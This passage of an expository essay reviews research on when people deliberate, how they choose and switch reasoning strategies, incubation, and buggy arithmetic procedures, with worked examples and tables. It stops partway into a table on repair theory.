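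It is harder to be sure that people weren't deliberating very quickly. The share of problems they got right both times did not fall when Bago and De Neys added the deadline and the dots. For syllogisms, it rose from 35% with instructions alone to 50% with both restrictions. However, Bago and De Neys excluded trials on which people missed the deadline or forgot the dots (about a sixth in the fourth experiment), and those may have been the trials on which people were trying to deliberate. De Neys acknowledges that no such experiment can exclude deliberation entirely, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds deliberation takes.

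In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) reported seven further studies of the bat-and-ball problem, which also went against the idea that good reasoners reach the right answer by correcting a wrong first one. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with giving a correct first answer and at only 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. People who do well on these problems seem to do so more because their first impressions are better than because they check more diligently.

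Deliberation still makes some difference. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which restricting deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of such tasks from 62% to 52%. He also cites experiments in which people who give the tempting wrong answer seem bothered by something about the problem. They usually take longer and are less confident than when they give the same kind of answer to a control problem, even under a deadline or a memory load, though a few studies have failed to find this.

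### Competing intuitions

De Neys's model is an attempt to explain that combination of unease and inaction. Each answer that comes to mind has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends on how firmly practice has tied the answer to features of the problem. A person's uncertainty depends on how close the two strengths are:

U = 1 − |I1 − I2|

Here I1 and I2 are the strengths of the two intuitions. If U rises above a threshold, she starts to deliberate. Otherwise she gives the answer from the stronger intuition.

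Suppose the threshold is 0.7. For one person, 10 cents has a strength of 0.9 and 5 cents a strength of 0.4. The difference is 0.5, so U is 1 minus 0.5, or 0.5. This is below the threshold, so she says 10 cents. The weaker intuition makes her less sure, but not enough to make her deliberate. Someone else also leans towards 10 cents at first, but for him the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7. The difference is 0.1, so U is 0.9, which is above the threshold, and he deliberates. If only one answer comes to mind, U is 1 minus its strength. If none does, U is 1 and deliberation is certain to begin.

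Once he is deliberating, he might suppress one of the answers, calculate a new one, or look for reasons to believe the one he prefers. The result then changes the strengths of the answers. If he tries 5 cents and finds that $0.05 and $1.05 add up to $1.10, the strength of that answer might rise to 0.9 while that of 10 cents drops to 0.3. U is then 0.4, which is below the threshold, so he stops. If he instead looks for an argument for 10 cents and finds none, the strength of that answer might fall from 0.8 to 0.75. U then rises to 0.95, and he continues. In this model, U explains both why people start deliberating and why they stop.

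One weakness of the model is that U depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Two faint hunches with strengths of 0.1 produce a U of 1, and so do two strong convictions with strengths of 0.9, although the second conflict surely deserves more thought. De Neys suggests multiplying by both strengths, so that U = (1 − |I1 − I2|) × I1 × I2. The faint pair then has a U of 0.01 and the strong pair 0.81. But when no answer comes to mind, both strengths are 0 and so is U, which would mean that people never deliberate about a completely unfamiliar problem. De Neys presents the formula only as an example of how one might refine the model, and it would need at least a separate rule for such cases.

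The model is hard to test because nobody can observe the strengths of the intuitions directly. Researchers infer them from people's answers and confidence, so almost any result will fit some choice of strengths. Bago and De Neys (2017) tried to manipulate the strengths in *Rise and fall of conflicting intuitions during reasoning* by changing the order of information in base-rate problems. They expected people to find whatever they read last most salient, so putting the base rates last would produce more correct answers both initially and after deliberation.

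The order of the information affected accuracy only in the final answers. With the numbers last, 29.7% of first answers and 41.6% of final answers were correct. With the numbers first, the figures were 31.8% and 24.3%, so people did worse after thinking it over. They changed a right answer to a wrong one on 12.1% of the problems and a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6%. Bago and De Neys explain this by supposing that intuitions grow, peak and decay at different rates. That may be true, but they came up with it after seeing the results. The experiment shows that extra time can take people away from a correct first impression, and that the order of two sentences affects whether they move toward the right answer or away from it.

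### Feeling of rightness

In *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, one of the replies printed alongside De Neys's model in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Newman and Thompson (2023) complained that he had neglected a large literature on the same questions. This literature is about metareasoning, which means monitoring one's own reasoning and deciding how, and how long, to continue.

One explanation is that people deliberate when they have a weak "feeling of rightness", the confidence that accompanies the first answer to come to mind. In Thompson's two-response studies, participants rated this feeling after their first answer, and lower ratings predicted more rethinking. Bago and De Neys also found that when people changed their answers, they had been less confident in the first and spent longer on the second, though they changed them on only about one problem in nine.

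De Neys regards the feeling of rightness as doing the same job as his U, and suggests combining the two accounts. But his model normally needs a rival answer to create doubt, while a feeling of rightness can come from much cruder cues. *We know what stops you from thinking forever* (Ackerman and Morsanyi, 2023) lists a person's beliefs about her own expertise, the time pressure she is under and whether a conclusion is believable. None of these requires her to have the right answer in mind. Someone who thinks she is bad at arithmetic may doubt 10 cents for that reason alone.

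If cues like these can start deliberation, then De Neys is wrong to think that only competing intuitions can get us out of the circle. He may be right that people need competing intuitions to tell *reliably* when to deliberate, because these cues are often misleading. For example, a believable conclusion feels right whether or not it follows from the premises. But perhaps people have no reliable signal. If they decide whether to check an answer by a feeling that is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct, we would expect many of them to answer 10 cents, as they do.

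Ackerman and Morsanyi also object to what they call the "mysterious" threshold because a model with a single fixed threshold cannot explain why reasoning time and choice of answer vary. Researchers have found that both vary with instructions to be logical, memory load, time pressure, anxiety, relevant knowledge and how much a person enjoys thinking. De Neys allows that the threshold may vary between tasks, but he has no theory of what changes it.

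They are also unconvinced by his account of stopping. If people deliberate for as long as U stays above the threshold, they argue, then someone who can't resolve a conflict is "doomed to think forever". Ackerman's own model has two stopping rules. In the first, a person compares her confidence in an answer with the level she is aiming for, which falls as time passes. She might want to be 90% sure at first but settle for 70% after two minutes, so she may then give an answer she was unwilling to give earlier, even though she is no more confident in it. The second rule is a time limit for each problem, after which she gives up, says that she doesn't know or asks for help. De Neys had already noted that people can't deliberate indefinitely, and suggested that the calculation of U include what people lose by neglecting other tasks (the next section discusses how people weigh such losses). But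 Ackerman's rules explain stopping more completely, because they also cover people who never find an answer they believe.

### Are the intuitions about logic?

Several critics accept that people often give the correct answer quickly but doubt that logical intuition produces it. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025) explain this doubt using arguments about a tumour in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*. Participants in these experiments are asked to rate how believable the conclusion is and ignore the logic.

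People rate the conclusion "the cancer is cured" as more believable when it comes after "if the tumour disappears then the cancer is cured; the tumour disappears" than when it comes after "if the tumour disappears then the cancer progresses; the tumour disappears". Only the first argument is valid, so many researchers have taken the difference as a sign that people register validity even when they aren't trying to. But the valid argument's conclusion also repeats part of its "if" sentence, while the invalid argument's conclusion doesn't.

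Separating the two explanations requires invalid arguments with and without such a match. "If the tumour disappears then the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumour disappeared" is invalid, since the cure might have had another cause, but its parts match. Changing the first premise to "if the tumour grows then the cancer is cured" removes the match and leaves the argument invalid. A person with an intuition for logic should rate the two alike. In an earlier experiment by Ghasemi's group, people rated the matching one higher, just as they had with the valid argument, so they were apparently responding to repeated words.

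Base-rate problems are open to a similar objection. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* (2022) argues that people who seem to respect the base rates may sometimes be reacting to a conspicuous number such as 995, whether or not it is statistically relevant. If so, the effect should weaken with less extreme numbers, such as 700 and 300. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) reports that earlier studies of this had given inconsistent results.

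De Neys's model can survive this, because the switch only requires a second answer that competes with the first, and a crude cue can supply one. De Neys allows that intuition may compute a stand-in for logic. But a stand-in is useful only when the surface of a problem happens to agree with its logic. If so, people will be worst at noticing that they need to deliberate when a problem looks unlike those they have practised on, which is often when deliberation would help most. In the bat-and-ball problem, it is easy to see why $1.10 and $1 bring 10 cents to mind. But the correct answer, 5 cents, comes from solving an equation, and it isn't clear what in the wording could suggest it to someone who had never met the problem.

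Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, takes a more conciliatory position by distinguishing between producing an answer and choosing it. De Neys's switch requires intuition to produce both answers, but people who don't deliberate may still usually choose 10 cents, and people who do may usually choose 5. Researchers could then keep a weaker form of exclusivity, in which an answer is only more or less likely to have come from deliberation. Dewey argues that they need something like this because they can't compare intuition with deliberation without some way to sort answers into the two groups. The two-response experiments show that this form of exclusivity would have to be quite weak. On the base-rate problems, a correct final answer was three times as likely to have been there from the start as to be a correction.

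### One process or two?

So far we have assumed that intuition and deliberation differ in kind, but some psychologists think they differ only in degree. De Neys stays neutral on this and observes that either view leaves open the question of what makes a person start to deliberate, because even if the difference is only one of degree, the person still has to decide when to think harder.

*Computational models of dual system reasoning* (Purcell, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) fitted six race models to data from two-response experiments. In a race model, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives whichever answer reaches a set level first. In the simplest of the six, the process works identically for the first and final answers. In others, the speed at which evidence builds up or the degree to which one answer inhibits the other can change between the two responses,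 in line with the idea that deliberation is a different process. The simplest model fitted best for about 70% of the participants. For a minority, the best fit was a model in which their confidence in the first answer altered how much evidence they required for the second.

The model comparison by Purcell and colleagues favours a single process only mildly. They describe the results as preliminary and were still testing whether their method can recover the right parameters from data where those parameters are known. Their measure for comparing models also penalises extra parameters, so a small change between the first and final answers might not have been enough to justify a more complicated model. And people in two-response experiments mostly repeat their first answer, which leaves few chances to detect a second process.

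### Five lights in a row

Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, looked for a gradual change in a task that people can only do in steps. They showed participants a machine with five coloured lights in a chain. Each pair of neighbouring lights was either always in the same state or always in opposite states. Participants first learned these relations by predicting one light from its neighbour, until they got at least 15 out of 16 right twice in a row. They then answered 40 questions about all pairs of lights, including pairs they had never seen together. To predict the fifth light from the first, they had to work along the chain. A diagram showed how the lights were connected, but not which neighbours matched.

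Half of the 162 people in the analysis had five seconds per question, and the others had no limit. Prystawski and Goodman expected the limit to stop people from reasoning in steps. They predicted that people with five seconds would do almost as well as the others on neighbouring lights, which they had memorised, but would have to guess on the rest.

Instead, accuracy dropped at every distance. The odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high without the limit as with it for neighbours, and about four times as high for lights further apart, so the limit did slightly more harm to the answers people had practised. People under pressure did worse than the others on distant lights, but the pattern looked more like the same reasoning done more carelessly than like guessing.

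A little algebra shows what careless reasoning should look like. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step and n the number of steps. A mistake turns "on" into "off" or the reverse, so a second mistake cancels the first, and the final answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. Write pₙ for the probability of being right after n steps. A person is right after n steps if she was right before and makes no mistake, or was wrong before and makes one:

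pₙ = pₙ₋₁(1 − e) + (1 − pₙ₋₁)e

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives 2pₙ − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2pₙ₋₁ − 1). Each step therefore multiplies the quantity 2p − 1 by the same factor, 1 − 2e. It starts at 1, because the state of the first light is given, so after n steps it is (1 − 2e)ⁿ. Solving for the probability:

p = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2

For example, with an error rate of 10%, the chance of being right after two steps is (1 + 0.8²)/2 = 0.82, which is 0.81 for no mistakes plus 0.01 for two mistakes that cancel. The table compares this with an error rate of 25%, and with a person who remembers the neighbouring pairs with 90% accuracy but guesses the rest.

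| Steps | 10% error per step | 25% error per step | Guesses beyond neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 82% | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 53% | 50% |

Raising the error rate from 10% to 25% lowers accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points at every distance, while a switch to guessing doesn't affect accuracy for neighbours but lowers it greatly for everything else. The results resembled the pattern produced by a higher error rate.

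Prystawski and Goodman also built a reasoner whose steps vary in quality. They trained small transformer language models from scratch on text that gave the states of neighbouring lights, such as "A=1" followed by "B=0". A transformer passes its input through a series of layers (eight in this case) and normally makes its prediction from the output of the last one. Prystawski and Goodman took predictions from earlier layers instead. The models still went along the chain one light at a time, but did less computation at each step. Predictions from earlier layers were generally less accurate, and accuracy declined steadily with distance along the chain. The sixth layer's predictions were roughly like the answers of people without a time limit, and the fourth layer's were roughly like those of people with one.

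The models show that a single process can produce the human pattern if each step gets less computation. The evidence that people follow the chain step by step comes from the participants, who took about 1.7 seconds longer over distant lights than over neighbouring ones when they had no time limit. The further increase from two steps to three or four was too small to be statistically reliable. The models aren't evidence that people reason step by step, because Prystawski and Goodman programmed them to work that way.

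People under time pressure also did surprisingly badly on neighbouring lights. If five seconds is enough for three or four rough steps, it should be enough for one careful step. Prystawski and Goodman suggest that deciding how much care to take on each question would itself take too much effort, so people settle on one level of care for all of them. The scoring may also explain part of the result, because the experiment counted late answers as wrong, which would lower accuracy at every distance, including for neighbouring lights. People might also have reasoned as carefully as ever but stopped when time ran out, which Prystawski and Goodman admit could produce similar results.

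Even if people did reason more roughly at each step, that would be compatible with dual-process theory. The theory is mainly about problems where a ready answer competes with the result of careful work. In this experiment every light was on half the time, so no quick answer was better than chance and nothing tempted people away from working along the chain. Defenders of the theory would expect people to deliberate on such a problem with or without a deadline, and to do it worse in a hurry. The experiment shows that deliberation can vary in quality, but a separate intuitive process could still exist and have had nothing to contribute here.

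The bat-and-ball problem has the opposite limitation, because it has a tempting answer but no adjustable number of steps. Prystawski and Goodman propose combining both features in one task by making some lights come on more often than others. A hurried participant could then just answer "on" for a light that is usually on. If people under pressure began to do this regardless of what the chain implied, a higher error rate per step could not explain their answers, and they would be changing how they reason.

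## How do people choose between strategies, and what does it cost to change?

Someone who has begun to deliberate still has to choose a strategy. She can add up a bill exactly or round the prices first, and she can study a chess position for ten seconds or ten minutes. In most theories, this choice is a trade-off between how often a strategy gives a good answer and how much time and effort it takes.

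Suppose a correct answer to a puzzle earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and each second spent subtracts c points. A careful strategy is right 90% of the time and takes 20 seconds, while a quick one is right 70% of the time and takes 4 seconds. On average, the careful strategy scores 0.9 − 20c and the quick one 0.7 − 4c. The careful strategy gains an extra 0.2 points before the time penalty but takes 16 seconds longer, so the two are equally good when c = 0.2/16 = 0.0125. The careful strategy is better when c is 0.005 (0.80 against 0.68), and the quick one is better when c is 0.02 (0.62 against 0.50).

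The value of a second depends on what else the person could do with it. On the last question of an exam with half an hour left, an extra second is worth almost nothing. But if she has a long queue of similar puzzles, she earns 0.7/4 = 0.175 per second with the quick strategy and only 0.9/20 = 0.045 with the careful one. A second is then worth far more than 0.0125, so she should use the quick strategy throughout.

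Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths built a theory of strategy selection on this kind of calculation in 2017. In their account, people learn from experience to predict, from a problem's features, how well each strategy will do and how long it will take, and they choose the one that best balances the two. Learning matters because working out the best strategy from scratch each time would itself take time. According to *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, this is so demanding that one of the founders of rational metareasoning eventually abandoned the approach.

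### Counting mental operations

Testing whether people make such trades requires a measure of effort. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, measured effort by counting the elementary operations each strategy used, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. They programmed ten strategies for choosing between options and ran each one on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions.

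People have several strategies for choosing between gambles whose payoffs depend on which outcome occurs. In the most thorough, they multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the products for each gamble, and pick the gamble with the highest total. In a lexicographic strategy, they look only at the most probable outcome and pick the gamble that pays most if it occurs. In an equal-weight strategy, they ignore the probabilities and compare the gambles' total payoffs. In elimination by aspects, they start with the most probable outcome, discard every gamble that pays less than some cutoff, and repeat this with the next most probable outcome until one gamble is left.

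Payne and colleagues scored accuracy on a scale where the thorough strategy gets 1 and a random choice gets 0. When the probabilities differed widely, the lexicographic strategy scored about 0.9 with about 40% of the operations the thorough strategy used. When the probabilities were similar, the equal-weight strategy scored 0.89 with about half the operations, at least when the problems could include options that were worse than others in every respect. No shortcut did well in all the problems, so anyone who wanted high accuracy with little effort would have to keep changing strategy.

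Time limits also affected which strategy was most accurate. With a maximum of 50 operations, the thorough strategy's score fell to about 0.2 in one kind of problem, while elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56 on average. Payne and colleagues suggest that under a tight limit, looking at every option briefly is more important than evaluating a few fully.

They then had 16 students make 40 choices between gambles, half of them with a 15-second limit. The probabilities and payoffs were behind boxes that opened only while the mouse was on them, so the software could record what each student looked at and in what order. Under the time limit, students opened about half as many boxes, spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67, and concentrated a little more on the most probable outcome. They also moved slightly from studying one gamble at a time towards comparing all the gambles on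 one outcome, which had worked better under time pressure in the simulations. This shift was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but students also divided their time less evenly across the outcomes, which is consistent with it.

The spread of the probabilities had a larger effect. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, students compared the options outcome by outcome far more often. The spread does not change how many operations a strategy needs, so saving effort can't explain the shift. The students seem to have shifted toward the strategy that would be more accurate. Under time pressure, they chose worse at first but caught up in the second half of the experiment, which suggests they learned to cope with the limit in less than an hour.

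### Children who know five ways to add

Children's arithmetic suggests how people could become sensitive to the benefits and drawbacks of strategies without calculating them. Siegler's *Transitions in Strategy Choices* reports that children described five ways of adding, including counting from one, remembering the answer, and counting up from the larger number, so that 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". Most children used at least three, and they counted up from the larger number on only 36% of the sums. Psychologists had long believed that six- and seven-year-olds add this way, and solution times seemed to confirm it because they rose steadily with the size of the smaller number. Siegler found the same pattern when all the sums were averaged together, which hid the other strategies. On the sums where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the smaller number explained 86% of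 the variation in solution times. On the others, it never explained as much as 40%, which is good evidence that the children's reports were accurate.

*Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* describes a later study by Siegler in which five-year-olds used eight strategies in all, and every child used more than one. But *Solving Math Problems Approximately* found that children kept to a single strategy much more often than adults did in an estimation task.

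Siegler wrote a computer simulation of how children choose between strategies. Each strategy has a strength that depends on how fast and accurate it has been, on the current problem and in general. The program chooses each strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. If counting from one has a strength of 2, counting up 5 and remembering 3, the program counts up half the time. If it chooses remembering, it states the answer it retrieves only if that answer is linked strongly enough to the problem. Otherwise it chooses again. A new strategy gets a temporary bonus because, with no record of success, it would otherwise rarely be chosen.

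The program learns to match strategies to sums. For 9 + 1, counting up from the larger number takes one count, while counting from one takes ten. For 5 + 5, counting up saves only five counts, and young children find it harder to count from 5 than from 1. Both the program and the children therefore count from one more often on 5 + 5 than on 9 + 1. The program's choices reflect both the number of counts saved and the difficulty of the counting, although it has no explicit step for weighing one against the other.

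The simulation can't invent strategies. To see how children do that, Siegler and Eric Jenkins studied nine four- and five-year-olds who didn't yet add by counting up from the larger number. They gave each child seven sums a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the children discovered the strategy. Some didn't notice, and said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. The biggest change came with sums like 24 + 3, where counting from one is very tedious. Within two sessions, counting up rose from 15% to 65% of the sums on which children counted at all, and they kept using it when the sums became ordinary again.

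### A hidden ball in a maze

People can also commit to part of an answer and reconsider it later. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this with a ball that enters an H-shaped maze and disappears from view. It goes left or right along the crossbar, then up or down, and stops at one of four exits. A click sounds when the ball enters the crossbar, another when it turns up or down, and a third when it stops. The ball moves at constant speed and the arms can differ in length, so a player has to infer its path from the time between clicks.

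Suppose the ball needs 0.5 seconds to cross the left half of the crossbar and 0.75 to cross the right, and a player hears a gap of about 0.65 seconds. She guesses that the ball went right. Each vertical arm on that side would take 0.625 seconds, but the next gap lasts less than 0.4, which is closer to the 0.375 seconds the upper left arm would take. If she remembers the first gap well enough, she can reconsider whether the ball went left. Ramadan and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning. Hierarchical reasoning, in their terms, means deciding between left and right first, then between up and down on that side. An ideal player would weigh all four paths together.

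Ramadan and colleagues first measured each person's sense of time in a simpler maze, and used this to predict which choices that person would make with each of four strategies. Across 47 people, choices best matched the strategy of picking one side first, then reconsidering if neither arm there fits the second gap. The eye movements of another four people also fitted this strategy. They tended to look left or right early, and were more likely to look across to the other side later if they had first looked the wrong way.

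Three variants of the task examined why people reason like this:

- In one, 42 people had to keep track of four invisible balls at once. They did much worse than their sense of time would have allowed, so weighing all four paths together is probably too hard.
- In another, 43 people heard the clicks either after seeing half of the maze or before. They judged the times less accurately when they had to recall them, so going back has a cost.
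- In the third, the same 43 people saw half of the maze while listening and could then ask to see the other half. When the ball had gone into the hidden half, people who had done better at recalling the clicks asked more often. Differences in recall accounted for about 17.5% of the variation.

MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems* (2025) says people decided whether to go back based on how good they believed their memory was, but the experiment measured only how good it actually was. People with an accurate sense of time may also have found it easier to hear that the clicks didn't fit the visible half. If that were the whole explanation, they should have asked less often than others when the ball was in the visible half. If they were simply more willing to go back, they should have asked more often whichever half the ball was in. Recall made no difference when the ball was in the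 visible half, which could happen if both explanations were partly true. The result is some evidence that people allow for the quality of their memory, but it leaves open whether they monitor it.

Ramadan and colleagues couldn't remove people's limits, so they trained small neural networks to do the task and varied the networks' limits. An attention bottleneck made a network choose left or right and then attend mainly to the arms on that side. Memory noise made the times less accurate whenever the network went back to them. As a third constraint, which they call rationality, they rewarded the network for choosing the exit that best fitted the inexact times it had received, even if the ball had gone elsewhere.

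| Constraints on the network | Its choices most resembled |
|---|---|
| No bottleneck | Weighing all four paths together |
| Bottleneck, no rationality | Hierarchical reasoning without going back |
| Bottleneck and rationality | Weighing all four paths together |
| Bottleneck, rationality and memory noise | Hierarchical reasoning with some going back, as in people |

Some of this follows from the design, since a network that has to choose a side before attending to the vertical arms will reason hierarchically to some extent. The effect of memory noise is more informative. With little noise, the network with all three constraints went back so freely that it chose like an ideal player, and with a lot of noise it rarely went back. Its behavior changed gradually between these extremes, so strategies with different names may lie on a single scale. The human evidence is less conclusive, because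 Ramadan and colleagues compared only a few strategies and acknowledge that an untested mixture might fit people better.

### How far ahead do people look?

Planning raises a similar problem, because every further step multiplies the possibilities. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences to consider. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes several ways people avoid considering them all. They stop considering a line of action that looks unpromising, break a problem into smaller ones, or look only a few steps ahead. In a "plan-until-habit" model, a person thinks ahead to a certain depth and then relies on a habitual impression of how good the resulting situation is. This is one way deliberation and associative judgement could work together on the same decision.

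In such models, another step of planning is worthwhile only if it could change what the person does. Suppose move A seems worth 10 points and move B 4. If looking further could raise B by at most 3 points, she has no reason to look, because she would choose A anyway. If there is a one in four chance that B is worth 12, she would gain 2 points in that case by switching, so looking is worth 0.5 points on average. She should look if the time it takes is worth less than that to her. People may use a simpler rule. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* suggests that a person may stop once the best plan so far is good enough, and that deciding when to stop may be separate from deciding how to plan.

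Chess players behave roughly as the cost-benefit account predicts. In a study of 12.5 million online games, players spent longer on positions where further thought would help them more, as estimated with a chess program. This effect was greater in stronger players. In a simpler game, where two players try to get four tokens in a row on a board of 36 squares, experts planned further ahead than novices and overlooked fewer features of the board. Researchers still dispute how much chess experts owe to deeper search, because some experimental evidence suggests that their advantage comes mainly from recognising patterns.

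When resources are short, people can plan fewer steps or plan each step less carefully. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which people traced a path through a moving lattice of discs to collect rewards. They preferred to look less far ahead or update their plans less often rather than be less precise. But in Prystawski and Goodman's experiment with five lights, hurried people seemed to take every step less carefully. The difference may be due to the tasks, since people could earn something from a partial path through the discs but needed the whole chain of lights to get an answer.

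### Delays after a switch

A strategy that is better on average may still not be worth adopting if switching to it takes too much time or effort. In 1995 Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed that even very simple changes of task slow people down slightly. Participants saw a letter and a digit together and alternated between judging the letter twice (vowel or consonant) and the digit twice (odd or even). They were slower just after each change, even though they always knew it was coming. More time to prepare shortened the delay but did not remove it.

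The delay from switching can be very short. *The Role of Task-Related Learned Representations in Explaining Asymmetries in Task Switching* reports an experiment in which additions took 1,367 milliseconds on average after another addition and 1,423 after a subtraction, a difference of about 4%. There was no reliable effect on errors.

These people switched between tasks, not between ways of doing the same task. Weis and Kunde (2024), in *Switching between different cognitive strategies induces switch costs*, had people judge whether two misaligned objects were the same, either by rotating one mentally or by turning it on a computer. Changing method slowed people down considerably, whether a cue told them to change or they chose to. People tended to repeat the method they had just used, and how much a cued change slowed a person moderately predicted how often they changed when free to choose.

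Even so, people, including children, can change strategy halfway through a problem. Ardiale and Lemaire (2013), in *Within-item strategy switching in arithmetic*, told third, fifth and seventh graders whether to round both numbers in a sum up or down. For 32 + 54, rounding down gives 80, which is 6 away from the exact answer, and rounding up gives 100, which is 14 away. After using the assigned method for one second, the children could switch to the other. They switched more often when the assigned method was the less accurate one, and older children were better at basing their decision on accuracy.

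Delays of a fraction of a second hardly matter for problems that take minutes. If switching to the careful strategy in the invented puzzle took an extra half-second, the switch would stop being worthwhile at a cost of about 0.0121 per second instead of 0.0125. Switching during a long proof or calculation probably causes larger problems, such as losing track of intermediate results, which these experiments don't measure.

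### The water jars

Failing to switch strategies can hurt performance much more than switching does. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out water using three jars. In one problem, jars A, B and C could hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal was to obtain 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units in B. People solved several problems in a row that all worked this way.

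Luchins then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 units (23 − 3 = 20). Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people without the practice usually found the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the practised method gives 42. Many of those who had practised it failed to solve this problem, although the short method works (28 − 3 = 25).

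Keeping to the long method on the problem with 23, 49 and 3 may be a sensible choice. It has worked every time, and searching for a shortcut would take time and might not turn one up. Siegler's simulation would do much the same, because it selects a strategy for a new problem entirely by how well each strategy has worked in general. Keeping to the long method is harder to defend on the problem where it fails, since people then have evidence against it. Like Schoenfeld's students who never changed course, they seem to have needed more than failure to make them look for another method. Luchins's short method was also easy to carry out, so the difficulty must have been in thinking of it.

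### Taking a break

Someone who can't think of another approach may set the problem aside and return to it later, which psychologists call incubation. In a 2009 meta-analysis of 117 studies, Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod found that such breaks help on average. Breaks helped more when the task was to produce many ideas than when it was an insight puzzle, and more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand. They helped less when people did something demanding during the break.

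A break may help because people forget an unhelpful approach. Someone who has stopped thinking about the long method for the water jars may notice the short one more easily. She may also be less tired. Neither explanation requires her to have kept working on the problem unconsciously.

In their unconscious-thought theory of 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and Loran Nordgren went further and claimed that people make better complex decisions when they stop thinking about them consciously. In a typical experiment, people read about the many good and bad features of four apartments, one of which was clearly the best. Some chose at once, some thought about it for a few minutes, and others spent the same time on a distracting task such as anagrams. In the original studies, the distracted people made the best choices.

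In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this experiment with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. Their meta-analysis showed that the earlier successes came from studies too small to be reliable. This doesn't contradict the benefits of incubation, because people in incubation studies usually work on the problem again after the break.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, makes a related proposal based on observing his own thinking. Besides instant intuition and explicit reasoning, he describes a third, slower kind of thinking, in which he takes in the relevant information, stops consciously thinking about it, and insights arrive unpredictably some time later. He considers it indispensable for the hardest problems, though he says it also takes a lot of explicit work before and after.

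Gao can't tell by introspection whether he kept reasoning during a break or simply forgot a bad approach. He would also more easily remember the breaks that ended in an insight. The apartment experiments don't refute his account, because they tested a few minutes of distraction and he is describing research problems that can take far longer. To test it properly, researchers would need to follow people through such problems, record the breaks that led nowhere as well as those that helped, and vary when people stopped working. But even if no reasoning continues in the background, a person who is stuck loses little by spending an hour on something else when another hour on the problem has little chance of success.

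## What formal procedures do people use on subproblems?

After choosing a strategy, people often carry out parts of it with a routine they learned years earlier. De Neys gives the example of 220 × 30. Few people know the answer by heart, but most learned at school how to multiply multiples of ten. They drop the zero from the end of each number, multiply 22 by 3 to get 66, and put the two zeros back to get 6,600.

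She has to remember the original numbers while she works out 22 × 3, because she will need them to count the zeros. The multiplication also produces 60 and 6, which she can forget once she has added them, but she must remember their sum, 66, while she counts. Most adults can manage this because they never have to remember more than a few items at once. For 637 × 829, the usual method produces subtotals of 509,600, 12,740 and 5,733, and she would have to remember the first two while calculating the third. *Learning to think mathematically* gives this product as an example of one that is nearly impossible to calculate mentally without special training, because short-term memory holds only about seven familiar items.

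A better procedure can reduce the load. The same chapter reproduces a page from an 1897 mental arithmetic textbook. One exercise is to find the cost of ploughing 32 acres at $3.75 an acre. The trick is to notice that $3.75 is 3/8 of $10. At $10 an acre the job would cost $320, and 3/8 of that is $120. But every price on the page suits the trick, so a pupil could finish all the exercises without learning to recognise when it applies.

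Whether a subproblem needs a procedure depends on the person. An adult remembers that 3 × 10 is 30, while an eight-year-old may add 10 + 10 + 10. De Neys points out that an adult who has to justify the answer may go back to the addition.

### Subtraction with a missing step

People also follow incorrect procedures. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton used the programmers' word "bug" for a small fault in a pupil's method that systematically produces wrong answers. In 306 − 187, the pupil has to borrow because 7 is larger than 6, but the next column contains a 0. The correct method is to take 1 from the 3, change the 0 to 9 and treat the 6 as 16. A pupil with one such bug changes the 0 and the 6 but leaves the 3 alone. She then computes 16 − 7 = 9, 9 − 8 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, and writes 219 instead of 119.

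Her answer is 100 too large because she added 90 to the tens and 10 to the units without taking 100 from anywhere. Someone who knows her bug can therefore predict her mistakes on other problems. For 3,006 − 1,807, they would expect her to write 1,299 instead of the correct 1,199.

Brown and Burton drew up a list of nine bugs and compared it with the answers of 1,325 students to 15 subtraction problems. Schoenfeld reports in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education* that they could attribute more than 40% of the errors to buggy procedures. On more than 20% of the answer sheets, every answer was what one of the bugs would produce, and another 20% or so came close. A group of 107 students had a bug in borrowing from zero and got all six problems that required it wrong. A teacher who only counted correct answers would have given them 60% and might have explained all of subtraction again, when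 they needed help with a single step.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, tried to explain where bugs come from. They proposed that a pupil who is missing a step gets stuck, improvises a small repair and carries on. Suppose she has never learned to borrow and tries 425 − 283 (the correct answer is 142). She writes 2 in the units column, then gets stuck in the tens column because she can't take 8 from 2. The table shows the answers that four repairs would give.

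| Repair | Answer |
|---|---|
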